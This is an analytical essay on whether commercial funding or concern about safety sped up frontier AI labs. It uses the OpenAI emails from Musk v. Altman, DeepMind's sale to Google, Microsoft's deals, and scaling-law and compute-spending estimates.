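# What drives frontier AI labs to go faster: funding and commercial incentives, or concern about safety?

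## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence?

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of their time. The best known are Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Training, testing and running a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. People in the field measure compute in operations (FLOP) or in money, and it costs so much that labs depend on rich investors or a rich parent company.

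Several founders of these companies had said openly that AI might be catastrophic. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected the cases on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human ability) and was an early advocate of work on its safety. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said around its launch in 2015 that AI would most likely end the world and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Anthropic's founders were safety researchers who left OpenAI to build what they presented as a more careful company.

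These companies then set the pace for everyone else. The dispute is about acceleration, meaning that frontier systems arrive earlier than they otherwise would have, and whether money or concern about safety caused it.

### The two theses

The safety thesis is that worry about advanced AI causing catastrophe led people to found, fund and staff frontier labs, and that frontier systems arrived earlier as a result. Alexander made the first half of this claim when he wrote that "the best AI capabilities companies got started by AI safety proponents", and for safety reasons. The second half is a stronger claim. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, quoted a passage that he credited to habryka and Ben Pace of LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. They regretted that people worried about AI had probably had a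 "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". Cowen welcomed that effect and called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. He had a separate reason for this view, which was that he expected talk of doom to hand AI to the national security establishment, and he did not expect it to behave like regulators in Brussels. That prediction could be right even if safety concerns did not lead people to build the labs.

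The funding thesis is the rival view, and it is easiest to examine as an argument:

1. More funding always helps capability research, the work meant to make AI systems able to do more.
2. An organisation with no safety concern has no reason to hesitate over compute, so it buys all that it can pay for.
3. Therefore money, and not safety concern, explains the acceleration.

Support for premise 1 comes largely from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without two further assumptions.

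One assumption is that rich, unworried organisations already believed that spending on compute would pay off. OpenAI (2024) published emails from Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist in its early years, that show him changing his mind about compute. In February 2016 he told Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair and main backer, that big clusters of machines were well worth getting but "play a less important role" than ideas. By July 2017 he was writing that fast enough computers were a necessary ingredient and that OpenAI's plans would need "large amounts of capital". If one of the best-informed people in the field could hold the first view in 2016, a company with plenty of cash and no fear of AI could have held it too, and would have hesitated over compute simply because it expected little from it. The emails are also awkward for the safety thesis, because they show Sutskever raising his estimate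 of what hardware could achieve, but nothing in them suggests that he became more frightened.

The funding argument's other unstated assumption is that concern about safety only ever holds an organisation back. Anyone who says that an unworried lab would scale "without hesitating" assumes that a worried one would hesitate. The safety thesis is that concern makes labs go faster, so relying on this assumption begs the question.

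### Three meanings of "drive"

Both sides say that something "drove" the labs, but they often mean different things by it. They may mean the motive, which is what the decision-makers were trying to achieve. They may mean an enabling condition, without which the decision-makers could not have acted, whatever they wanted. Or they may mean the counterfactual difference, which is how much later the same systems would have come without a particular decision, person or company.

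In 2019 OpenAI, which had begun as a nonprofit, set up a capped-profit company that limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control. Altman explained the motive in a text message of October 2022, which OpenAI later published. He wrote that the organisation needed so much capital that it saw no other structure that would still let it "give the AGI to humanity", and that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work.) The plan depended on commercial investment. The Fletcher School, in an account of OpenAI's restructuring, put Microsoft's first investment at $1 billion and its total by 2024 at more than $13 billion, in exchange for a share of future profits capped at 100 times the initial investment. If Altman's account is true, OpenAI had a safety motive for the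 decision and needed commercial funding to carry it out, and the two are compatible. We can't tell from either fact whether Google would have built similar models at the same time, which is the counterfactual question.

However, conditions can turn into motives. The Fletcher School also wrote that the money from a $6.6 billion round in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit business without the cap. OpenAI settled the terms of its conversion with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Leaders who face a debt of that size have a commercial reason to act that they didn't have before they took the money, even if their original reasons haven't changed.

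At DeepMind, by contrast, concern about safety helped bring in money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to take the dangers of superintelligent AI seriously, played a role in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. The journalist Keach Hagey (2025) identifies that funder as Peter Thiel in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. It would be odd to classify the introduction as only about money or only about safety.

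### Fear of the machine and fear of its owner

The word "safety" also covers two different worries, and a person can have either without the other. Safety concern is the worry that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, held strongly enough to affect decisions. Control concern is the worry that the wrong people will own or direct advanced AI, even if it works as they intend.

According to an argument that has circulated on forums where AI safety researchers write, the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI acted largely because they feared that somebody else would reach AGI first and use it to impose their values on the world. The reasoning is that rushing towards AGI makes sense to someone who sees it as a route to nearly unlimited power, but much less sense to someone who thinks it would destroy most of what we value no matter who switches it on. If the argument is right, a good part of what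 people call safety-driven acceleration came from distrust of rivals.

For OpenAI, the private record supports this fairly well. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Nine months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman raised the same fear about Musk himself. They told him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", that Musk was worried Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, and that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which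 Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

The same correspondence also contains concern about safety, though less of it. In June 2015 Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". In January 2018 Brockman urged more effort on the problem of controlling AI systems, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". That is a very clear statement of safety concern, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that beating Google was the main goal. These emails concern neither Anthropic nor xAI, so applying the OpenAI evidence to those companies would require further argument.

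### The choice as a formula

A little notation helps to see why worry can push in either direction. Suppose that a lab chooses an amount of compute C so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

V(C) − K(C) − λH(C)

V(C) is the value the lab expects to get from the compute, K(C) is what the compute costs, and H(C) is the expected harm. The weight λ (lambda) is how much the lab cares about harm relative to everything else.

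When λ = 0, the last term disappears. Only cost limits C, and the lab keeps buying compute until one more dollar of it brings in only one more dollar of value. This much of premise 2 is correct. But the lab won't necessarily buy "all the compute it could", because a lab that expects V to be small will stop before it runs out of money.

With λ above 0, the lab stops buying compute when the extra value of more compute equals its extra cost plus λ times the extra harm. If more compute increases expected harm, the worried lab buys less than an indifferent lab with the same budget. But H also includes the harm done if a rival wins. A lab that thinks its own scaling makes a reckless rival less likely to win may conclude that more compute lowers H. Its worry is then a reason to buy *more* than the indifferent lab would.

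The numbers in this example are invented. If the lab abstains, a rival reaches AGI first and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If the lab scales, it has a 50% chance of being first, and the risk in that case is 6% because it is more careful. If nothing else changed, scaling would lower the risk to 8%, the average of 6% and 10%. But a second competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds some risk whoever wins.

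| Choice | Risk if the lab is first | Risk if the rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | – | 10% | 10% |
| Scale, racing adds 1 point | 7% | 11% | 9% |
| Scale, racing adds 3 points | 9% | 13% | 11% |

So a lab that cares only about preventing catastrophe should scale in one case and abstain in the other, and the cases differ by two percentage points, a difference nobody knows how to measure. In general, scaling lowers the risk when racing adds fewer percentage points of risk than the lab's chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage over the rival, which here is ½ × 4, or 2 points. Both numbers are the lab's estimates of itself, so a founder who overrates the company's chances or its carefulness will conclude too often that scaling is the responsible choice.

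The example also leaves out time. If the lab abstains, AGI probably comes later, and safety researchers can use the extra years. Alexander put this as a choice between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook building it in 2044. He leaned towards OpenAI, on the grounds that it would at least try whatever half-finished safety measures existed by then, but he admitted that he had made up the dates and that a gap of thirty years might change the answer. In the example, a delay that cut the rival's risk from 10% to 8% would be enough to make abstaining better than scaling even when racing adds only 1 point. (A delay might also leave a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could make later progress abrupt, which counts on the other side.)

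A founder motivated only by control concern, meaning worry about who ends up in charge, will weigh the difference between himself and his rival but has no reason to weigh the extra accidents that a race produces. He needs only to trust himself more than his rival to favour scaling, and most people readily do. The distinction between the two concerns matters a great deal for the safety thesis because safety concern can favour either racing or stopping, depending on the founder's assumptions, whereas control concern nearly always favours racing.

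### Kinds of evidence

If the funding thesis is right, rich companies with no safety concern should have bought compute about as early and as heavily as the worried labs did, and spending should have risen when money became available. If the safety thesis is right, worried people should have been involved in decisions to scale before richer, less worried companies made similar ones, and they should have cited fear as a reason in their private papers. Documents are mainly useful for establishing motive, and contracts for establishing what made scaling possible. No documents record what would have happened without OpenAI, so one has to compare labs with each other and then guess. Guesses about the difference in timing range from a few months to more than a decade.

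A reasonable ranking of evidence about motive, from most to least trustworthy, is private records made at the time, actions that required a sacrifice, sworn testimony, public statements and later recollection. The ranking reflects how much a person stood to gain by misleading the audience and how much time they had to revise their account.

Much of the best material became public through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. The papers included Brockman's personal notes. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge quoted them in her order sending the case to trial, including a line from 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He wrote this within months of emailing Musk that it doesn't matter who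 wins if everyone dies. The notes deserve more weight than the email, because Brockman wrote the notes for himself and wrote the email to a donor known to fear AI. The email may still have been sincere. The notes mention freedom of choice alongside money, and in September 2017 he and Sutskever confessed to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return" a few years off "drive our decisions", and called that attitude wrong. They would have had little reason to write that if they were indifferent to the mission.

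Private records can also mislead, because somebody chooses which ones to release. OpenAI published its emails during a lawsuit, on a page arguing that Musk had wanted a for-profit company all along, and both sides chose their exhibits to win. A document that embarrasses the party who released it is therefore stronger evidence than one that flatters them. An internal email is also stronger evidence when the writer has no need to sound high-minded. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced one that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, proposing to release a small model that people could run on their own machines. In the passage Willison quoted, Altman gave competitive reasons. The release would discourage others from releasing similar models, and it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

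The next kind of evidence is what people gave up, because it is easier to lie in an email than to give up a fortune. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that OpenAI should announce a $1 billion funding commitment, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. "This is real," he wrote, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. Under cross-examination in 2026 he said he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. That is less than 4% of the $1 billion. It is still a large gift, and Musk had told the other founders in 2017 that he would stop funding what might turn into their startup. But the pledge by itself is poor evidence of how much he was willing to pay for safety.

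Some of the early researchers made clearer sacrifices. Brockman's notes on pay from February 2016 listed a salary of $275,000 for members of the founding team, plus a small amount of stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. He chose OpenAI, so something other than pay mattered to him, but concern about safety, concern about control and the wish to work with brilliant colleagues would all have led to the same choice.

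Sworn testimony ranks lower than the risk of a perjury charge might suggest, because the most important witnesses in this case had enormous stakes in the outcome. Brockman testified that his share of OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026), and Musk owned a competitor. The judge said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026). The jurors heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses (Local News Matters, *The jury leaves us hanging*), but they never had to say whom they believed. They found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so neither side can cite the result as a finding about the founders'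 motives.

Public statements are weaker evidence still, since companies write them to achieve something. In December 2015 Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of OpenAI's launch announcement, which presented it as a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". When Musk sent his draft, he told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent". A few weeks later Sutskever said of the promise of openness that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AGI came closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". The founders therefore had reason to publish the announcement whether or not they believed it.

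Later recollection is the weakest evidence, and arguments for the safety thesis rely on it too heavily. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind to get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai"; the newsletter Smoking Robot reproduced the text. Altman was writing more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, about a man who was by then publicly attacking companies like his, so the compliment may have been partly a jab. When he proposed the project to Musk in May 2015, he named only Google as a competitor and did not mention Yudkowsky.

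## Is more funding always better for capability research?

The funding thesis begins with the premise that more funding always helps capability research. A lab can make its models more capable by paying for a bigger final training run, which produces the model it releases. It can also run more experiments beforehand, hire more researchers, collect or generate more data, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Public discussion is mostly about final training runs, but they seem to take up a small part of the budget.

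### Where the money goes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, broke down OpenAI's 2024 compute spending using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models, largely for customers) and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost for 2024 at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into a total of $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

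The same analysts estimated how much of this went to final runs by working out the cost of each model that OpenAI released or announced over roughly the same period. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 chips by 90 to 165 days of running time, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 would cost about $350 million. All the final runs came to about $500 million, or a tenth of the R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. The total is uncertain because the documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter's figures were projections. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over four years, the share of final runs was even lower, at about 7%.

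Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Such companies can copy what already works, so one would expect them to explore less than OpenAI. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If exploration accounts for most R&D compute spending, some of what a leading lab pays for also helps its competitors, and the field gets more from the money than the lab does.

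Staff are the other large cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and another that frontier labs' total staff doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025.

### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave labs an early estimate of the return on training compute. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A model's error was high if it gave a low probability to the word or word fragment that actually came next in a text. For a lab that chose the best model size for its budget and had plenty of data, they found that

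error ∝ C^−0.05

where C is training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a fall of about 11%. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79, a fall of about 21%. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, which is roughly a million. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, where he described the returns as extremely diminishing.

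Those figures date from 2020. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that labs had been dividing their compute badly between model size and training data. The earlier advice to a lab with ten times the compute was to make its model about 5.5 times larger and its training data only 1.8 times larger. The new advice was to increase both by about 3.2 times. Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled their training runs. Training programs make smaller adjustments to a model as a run goes on, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run instead of fitting it to the run's length. This made training on less data look less effective than it could be.

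As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the data, and beat it on a wide range of tests. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training Megatron-Turing took almost 50% more compute than training Chinchilla, so its funders spent more for a weaker model.

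The corrected law also has a floor:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training data, and the other letters are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grow, but no amount of spending changes E, the irreducible term, which represents the unpredictability of text itself. People can finish a sentence in many ways, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and got 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Their correction supported the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter.

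The table below starts from Chinchilla's size and data and lets both grow equally, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Training compute | Error under the 2020 law (start = 100) | Error under the corrected law | Part of that error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Chinchilla | 100 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 10 times | 89 | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| 100 times | 79 | 1.89 | 0.07 |

So a hundredfold increase takes only about 4% off the total error, but it removes more than half of the part that anyone can remove. (Chinchilla is already larger than any model in the fitted data, so all of these numbers are extrapolations.)

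### Why small improvements can be worth buying

Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute lowers a model's next-word error by only about 11%. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the lower error allows the model to do, since nobody pays for lower error in itself. A contributor to the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* remarked that, on one standard test, a model with an error of 0.90 bits per character was largely useless while one at 0.80 was useful, and that nothing obvious about the numbers explained why. That difference is also about 11%, or roughly ten times the compute.

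Long tasks are one reason why usefulness might jump like this. If any mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, a model that errs on 1% of steps finishes the task 37% of the time, and a model that errs on 0.5% of steps finishes it 61% of the time. (Next-word error isn't the same thing as error per step, so this only illustrates how small differences can add up.)

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was over ten times larger than any earlier neural network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled that most people, himself included, were surprised when the benefits of size didn't run out. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* made the fair objection that, although GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2, the abilities people most want might appear only when a model's error is almost as low as it can go, which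 no realistic budget would achieve. A scaling law can't rule this out, because it predicts error and not abilities. The objection is weaker for abilities that customers pay for, and OpenAI's revenue was around $3.7 billion in 2024, although the company was still losing a lot of money.

A scaling law also applies only to a fixed set of methods, and much of the R&D money goes into improving them. Most of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected imply that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. Even at the lower rate, two years of research would cut it by a factor of nine. But some of this progress may depend on large budgets. In one of the estimates, the yearly improvement is 2.5 times for frontier models and only 1.5 times for small ones, so a lab that couldn't afford large runs would benefit less from the same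 ideas.

### Scarce chips and scarce people

More funding helps capability research only if the lab can buy what it needs. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital may slow the growth of compute. The supply of advanced chips can't grow much in the short run, so when every lab has more money, part of it raises prices and part moves chips between labs. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which builds the Grok models, has rented out some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Some of the renter's research gains from such a deal may be offset by losses to the owner's research. Extra funding can therefore accelerate one lab much more than the field as a whole.

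Experienced researchers also take a long time to train. Higher salaries mostly move them between labs, and sometimes fail to attract them, as when Wojciech Zaremba chose OpenAI over Facebook. When more researchers work in parallel, some duplicate each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes it in a model of AI research.

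A lab short of researchers may be able to compensate with more chips, depending on the elasticity of substitution between the two. This number measures how far a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of this number for AI research.

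Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, then produced two contradictory estimates of how well compute can substitute for staff. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured compute in operations, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes chips a good substitute for people. When they measured it as the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest model, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra experiments achieve nothing without extra people. The results differ because operations became much cheaper over the decade, while models grew so fast that each experiment near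 the frontier became more expensive.

The effect of buying more compute depends heavily on which estimate is right. Suppose that compute and staff start out equally important, and a lab buys ten times the compute but hires nobody. Its effective research effort rises to about 4.6 times its original level if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if the elasticity is zero.

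I would not put much weight on either number, and the weakest point is the data on research compute.

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of the compute used in final runs, at every lab and in every year. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was closer to nine times that of its final runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a change in the ratio over the years would distort their estimates, though a constant error would not. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a middle case, in which compute bottlenecks cut the returns to research to about a third, and proposes better tests, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

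These estimates come from a debate about whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. They matter less for funding, because a rich lab can buy both chips and research labor. Complementarity holds the lab back only when it can't buy one of them soon. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum debate from February 2026, one commenter predicted that AI researchers would be comparatively more important than in recent years. If so, the shortage of talent will limit the effect of extra funding more than it has so far.

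### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

Even when a lab can buy more compute, the largest possible training run may be a poor use of it. OpenAI trained each GPT model before GPT-5 on more compute than the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Labs first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it for particular kinds of task. Until about September 2024, they typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then researchers found better post-training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI suggests that a lab could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

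The new methods explain how a cheaper run could produce a better model, but applying them to a model as big as GPT-4.5 might have produced a better one still. OpenAI probably didn't do this because it was short of time, compute for the necessary experiments and suitable data. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. This explanation is an inference from outside the company, but it fits the spending figures. OpenAI's R&D compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so a smaller final run didn't mean a smaller research effort. Epoch AI also expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably needing more than GPT-4.5.

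Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth with more than three times the compute used for GPT-4, but the model didn't clearly outperform the best models from competing labs.

### Never harmful, or always worth the price?

"More funding is always better" can mean that extra money never reduces what a lab can do, so V(C), the value of compute, never falls as C grows. It can also mean, more strongly, that every extra dollar buys at least a dollar's worth of capability, so V(C) always rises at least as fast as K(C), the cost of compute.

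The stronger claim is very hard to defend. Each further reduction in error costs many times more than the last, so the claim holds only if each reduction is also worth many times more. That may be true for a while, around the point where a model becomes useful, but there is no reason to expect it at every scale.

The weaker claim, that extra funding can't leave a lab worse off, would hold if funding were a gift, because the lab could keep the cash whenever another training run looked useless. But investors want something in return, and their terms can be demanding, like the debt clause in OpenAI's 2024 funding round. A lab that has promised growth may also have to release a product before its researchers are ready. The pressure on GPT-5 shows the harm a deadline can do, although that pressure came from competitors and customers at least as much as from investors.

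Product work also uses chips and people that could have gone to research. Inference took a little over a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. But that $1.8 billion supported most of a business with about $3.7 billion in revenue, so counting only compute, the products more than paid for themselves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which firms spend on chips to make even better models. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual firms. It is harder to estimate how much of researchers' attention products take up, because outsiders can't see how many of a lab's staff are researchers and how many are engineers.

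Product work would have to distract researchers a great deal to outweigh the benefit of more money, though. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A lab with that much compute could lose half of its researchers' time to products and still run experiments that a small nonprofit could not afford.

Extra funding nearly always increases the capability research a lab can do, provided that the lab can buy chips and hire people, and that the benefit of the money outweighs the drawbacks of the investors' terms. This explains why ambitious labs seek money, but it doesn't show that they will spend it on compute, because that depends on what their leaders expect the next tenfold increase in compute to achieve.

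## Why did DeepMind and OpenAI turn to large companies for money?

By the end of 2019, the two best-known labs founded by people who worried about AI relied on very large companies. DeepMind had sold itself to Google in 2014, and OpenAI had just accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The usual explanation is that frontier research had become too expensive to fund any other way. This explains fairly well why the founders sought money, but not why they wanted to do such expensive research.

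### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind was four years old and had few results when Google bought it. Until then, early backers such as Peter Thiel had paid for its research. According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also tried to buy the company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, bought it for $650 million, and Hassabis received $136 million from the sale. (*Book Review*, an essay on the same biography, gives the price as $500 million.) DeepMind stayed in London, and Hassabis could research more or less whatever he liked.

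According to the essay, DeepMind sold itself because its route to superintelligence would have been slower and riskier without a rich backer. Any ambitious scientist might worry about being slow, but "riskier" could mean riskier for the company or for the world.

The conditions DeepMind's leaders attached to the sale are better evidence of concern about safety. The Information's *News Bulletin* reported in January 2014 that Google had beaten Facebook to the purchase and was creating an ethics board. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, pressed Google hardest to agree to a board for ethics and safety, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography. Founders who wanted only to get rich would have had no reason to ask for such a board, since it couldn't raise the price and might have put some buyers off.

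Google never published a list of the board's members. DeepMind's leaders later spent years asking for a separate legal structure, and The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended those talks. They had negotiated for safeguards when several rich companies wanted to buy DeepMind, but once Google owned it they had much less to bargain with. (Much of the inside story comes from Hassabis himself, since Mallaby spoke to him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. It is therefore mostly later recollection.)

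Two messages in *OpenAI Email Archives* suggest what DeepMind gained from the sale. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding compute. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $20 billion that year. Six months before Karpathy's message, Ilya Sutskever had written that DeepMind rented 5,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most neural networks) from Google Brain, a separate Google lab, for its Go-playing program AlphaGo. Both men were outsiders estimating a competitor's resources. If Karpathy's figure is about right, running DeepMind for three years cost Google more than buying it, and few donors could have kept that up. But DeepMind still had to ration its compute. Sutskever had heard that when people at Google Brain ran neural networks, they used up everyone's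 quotas at DeepMind.

### Musk's quarrel with Page

The year after Google bought DeepMind, Musk helped found a competitor, OpenAI. In court in 2026, he traced the decision to an argument with Page, who called him a "speciesist" when he said he would prefer that AI not wipe out humanity. According to Mint, Musk testified that this was "fundamentally" why OpenAI existed. He was suing his co-founders at the time, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution. The date of the argument is also uncertain, since Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson placed it in 2013, before the sale of DeepMind.

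If the story is true, Musk's concerns about safety and about who controlled AI were closely connected. He didn't want Google to own advanced AI partly because he thought one of its founders would not mind a catastrophe. What he wrote about DeepMind in 2016 is closer to a different concern, that Google would build a perfectly obedient system and use it to rule the world.

Altman's early proposals combined worry about AI with ideas about who should control it and what its builders should earn. In May 2015 he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and its staff would receive "startup-like compensation if it works". In June he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz should govern it. The five would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when that wasn't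 obvious. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure didn't seem optimal, and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. The idea of a for-profit company therefore came from Musk, before OpenAI's public launch.

OpenAI faced the cost of competing with Google almost immediately. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. Musk's pledge of $1 billion did little to help, since he paid only about $38 million of it. Other donors gave the nonprofit over $90 million, while OpenAI put Musk's share at under $45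 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). Musk testified that he contributed more than $100 million, but that figure includes the value of his reputation, which OpenAI could not spend on GPUs.

### Microsoft's offer in 2016

Microsoft first offered OpenAI a large amount of compute in September 2016. Its draft terms offered $60 million of cloud computing over three years for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would try Microsoft's software, adopt it where that made sense, and help promote its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft was open with OpenAI about its own commercial goals: accelerating deep learning on Azure, attracting "a net new audience of next generation developers", and joint publicity.

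Musk told Altman that the offer made him feel nauseous. He wanted no promise to "evangelize" and no contract, so that either side could leave at any time. Altman had already persuaded Microsoft to drop the promotion requirement, and within a few days Microsoft agreed to a $50 million deal without it. Musk accepted on condition that Microsoft didn't use the deal in its marketing, and said that not looking like Microsoft's servant was worth far more than $50 million. OpenAI could still be selective about a backer's terms because its research didn't yet depend on having much more hardware than anyone else.

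### From millions to billions

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In the past a large cluster had only let a lab run many experiments at once, so universities could keep up. Researchers had now learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and a lab needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. Each experiment in OpenAI's project to master the video game Dota 2 already used more than a thousand processor cores. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk asked for "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

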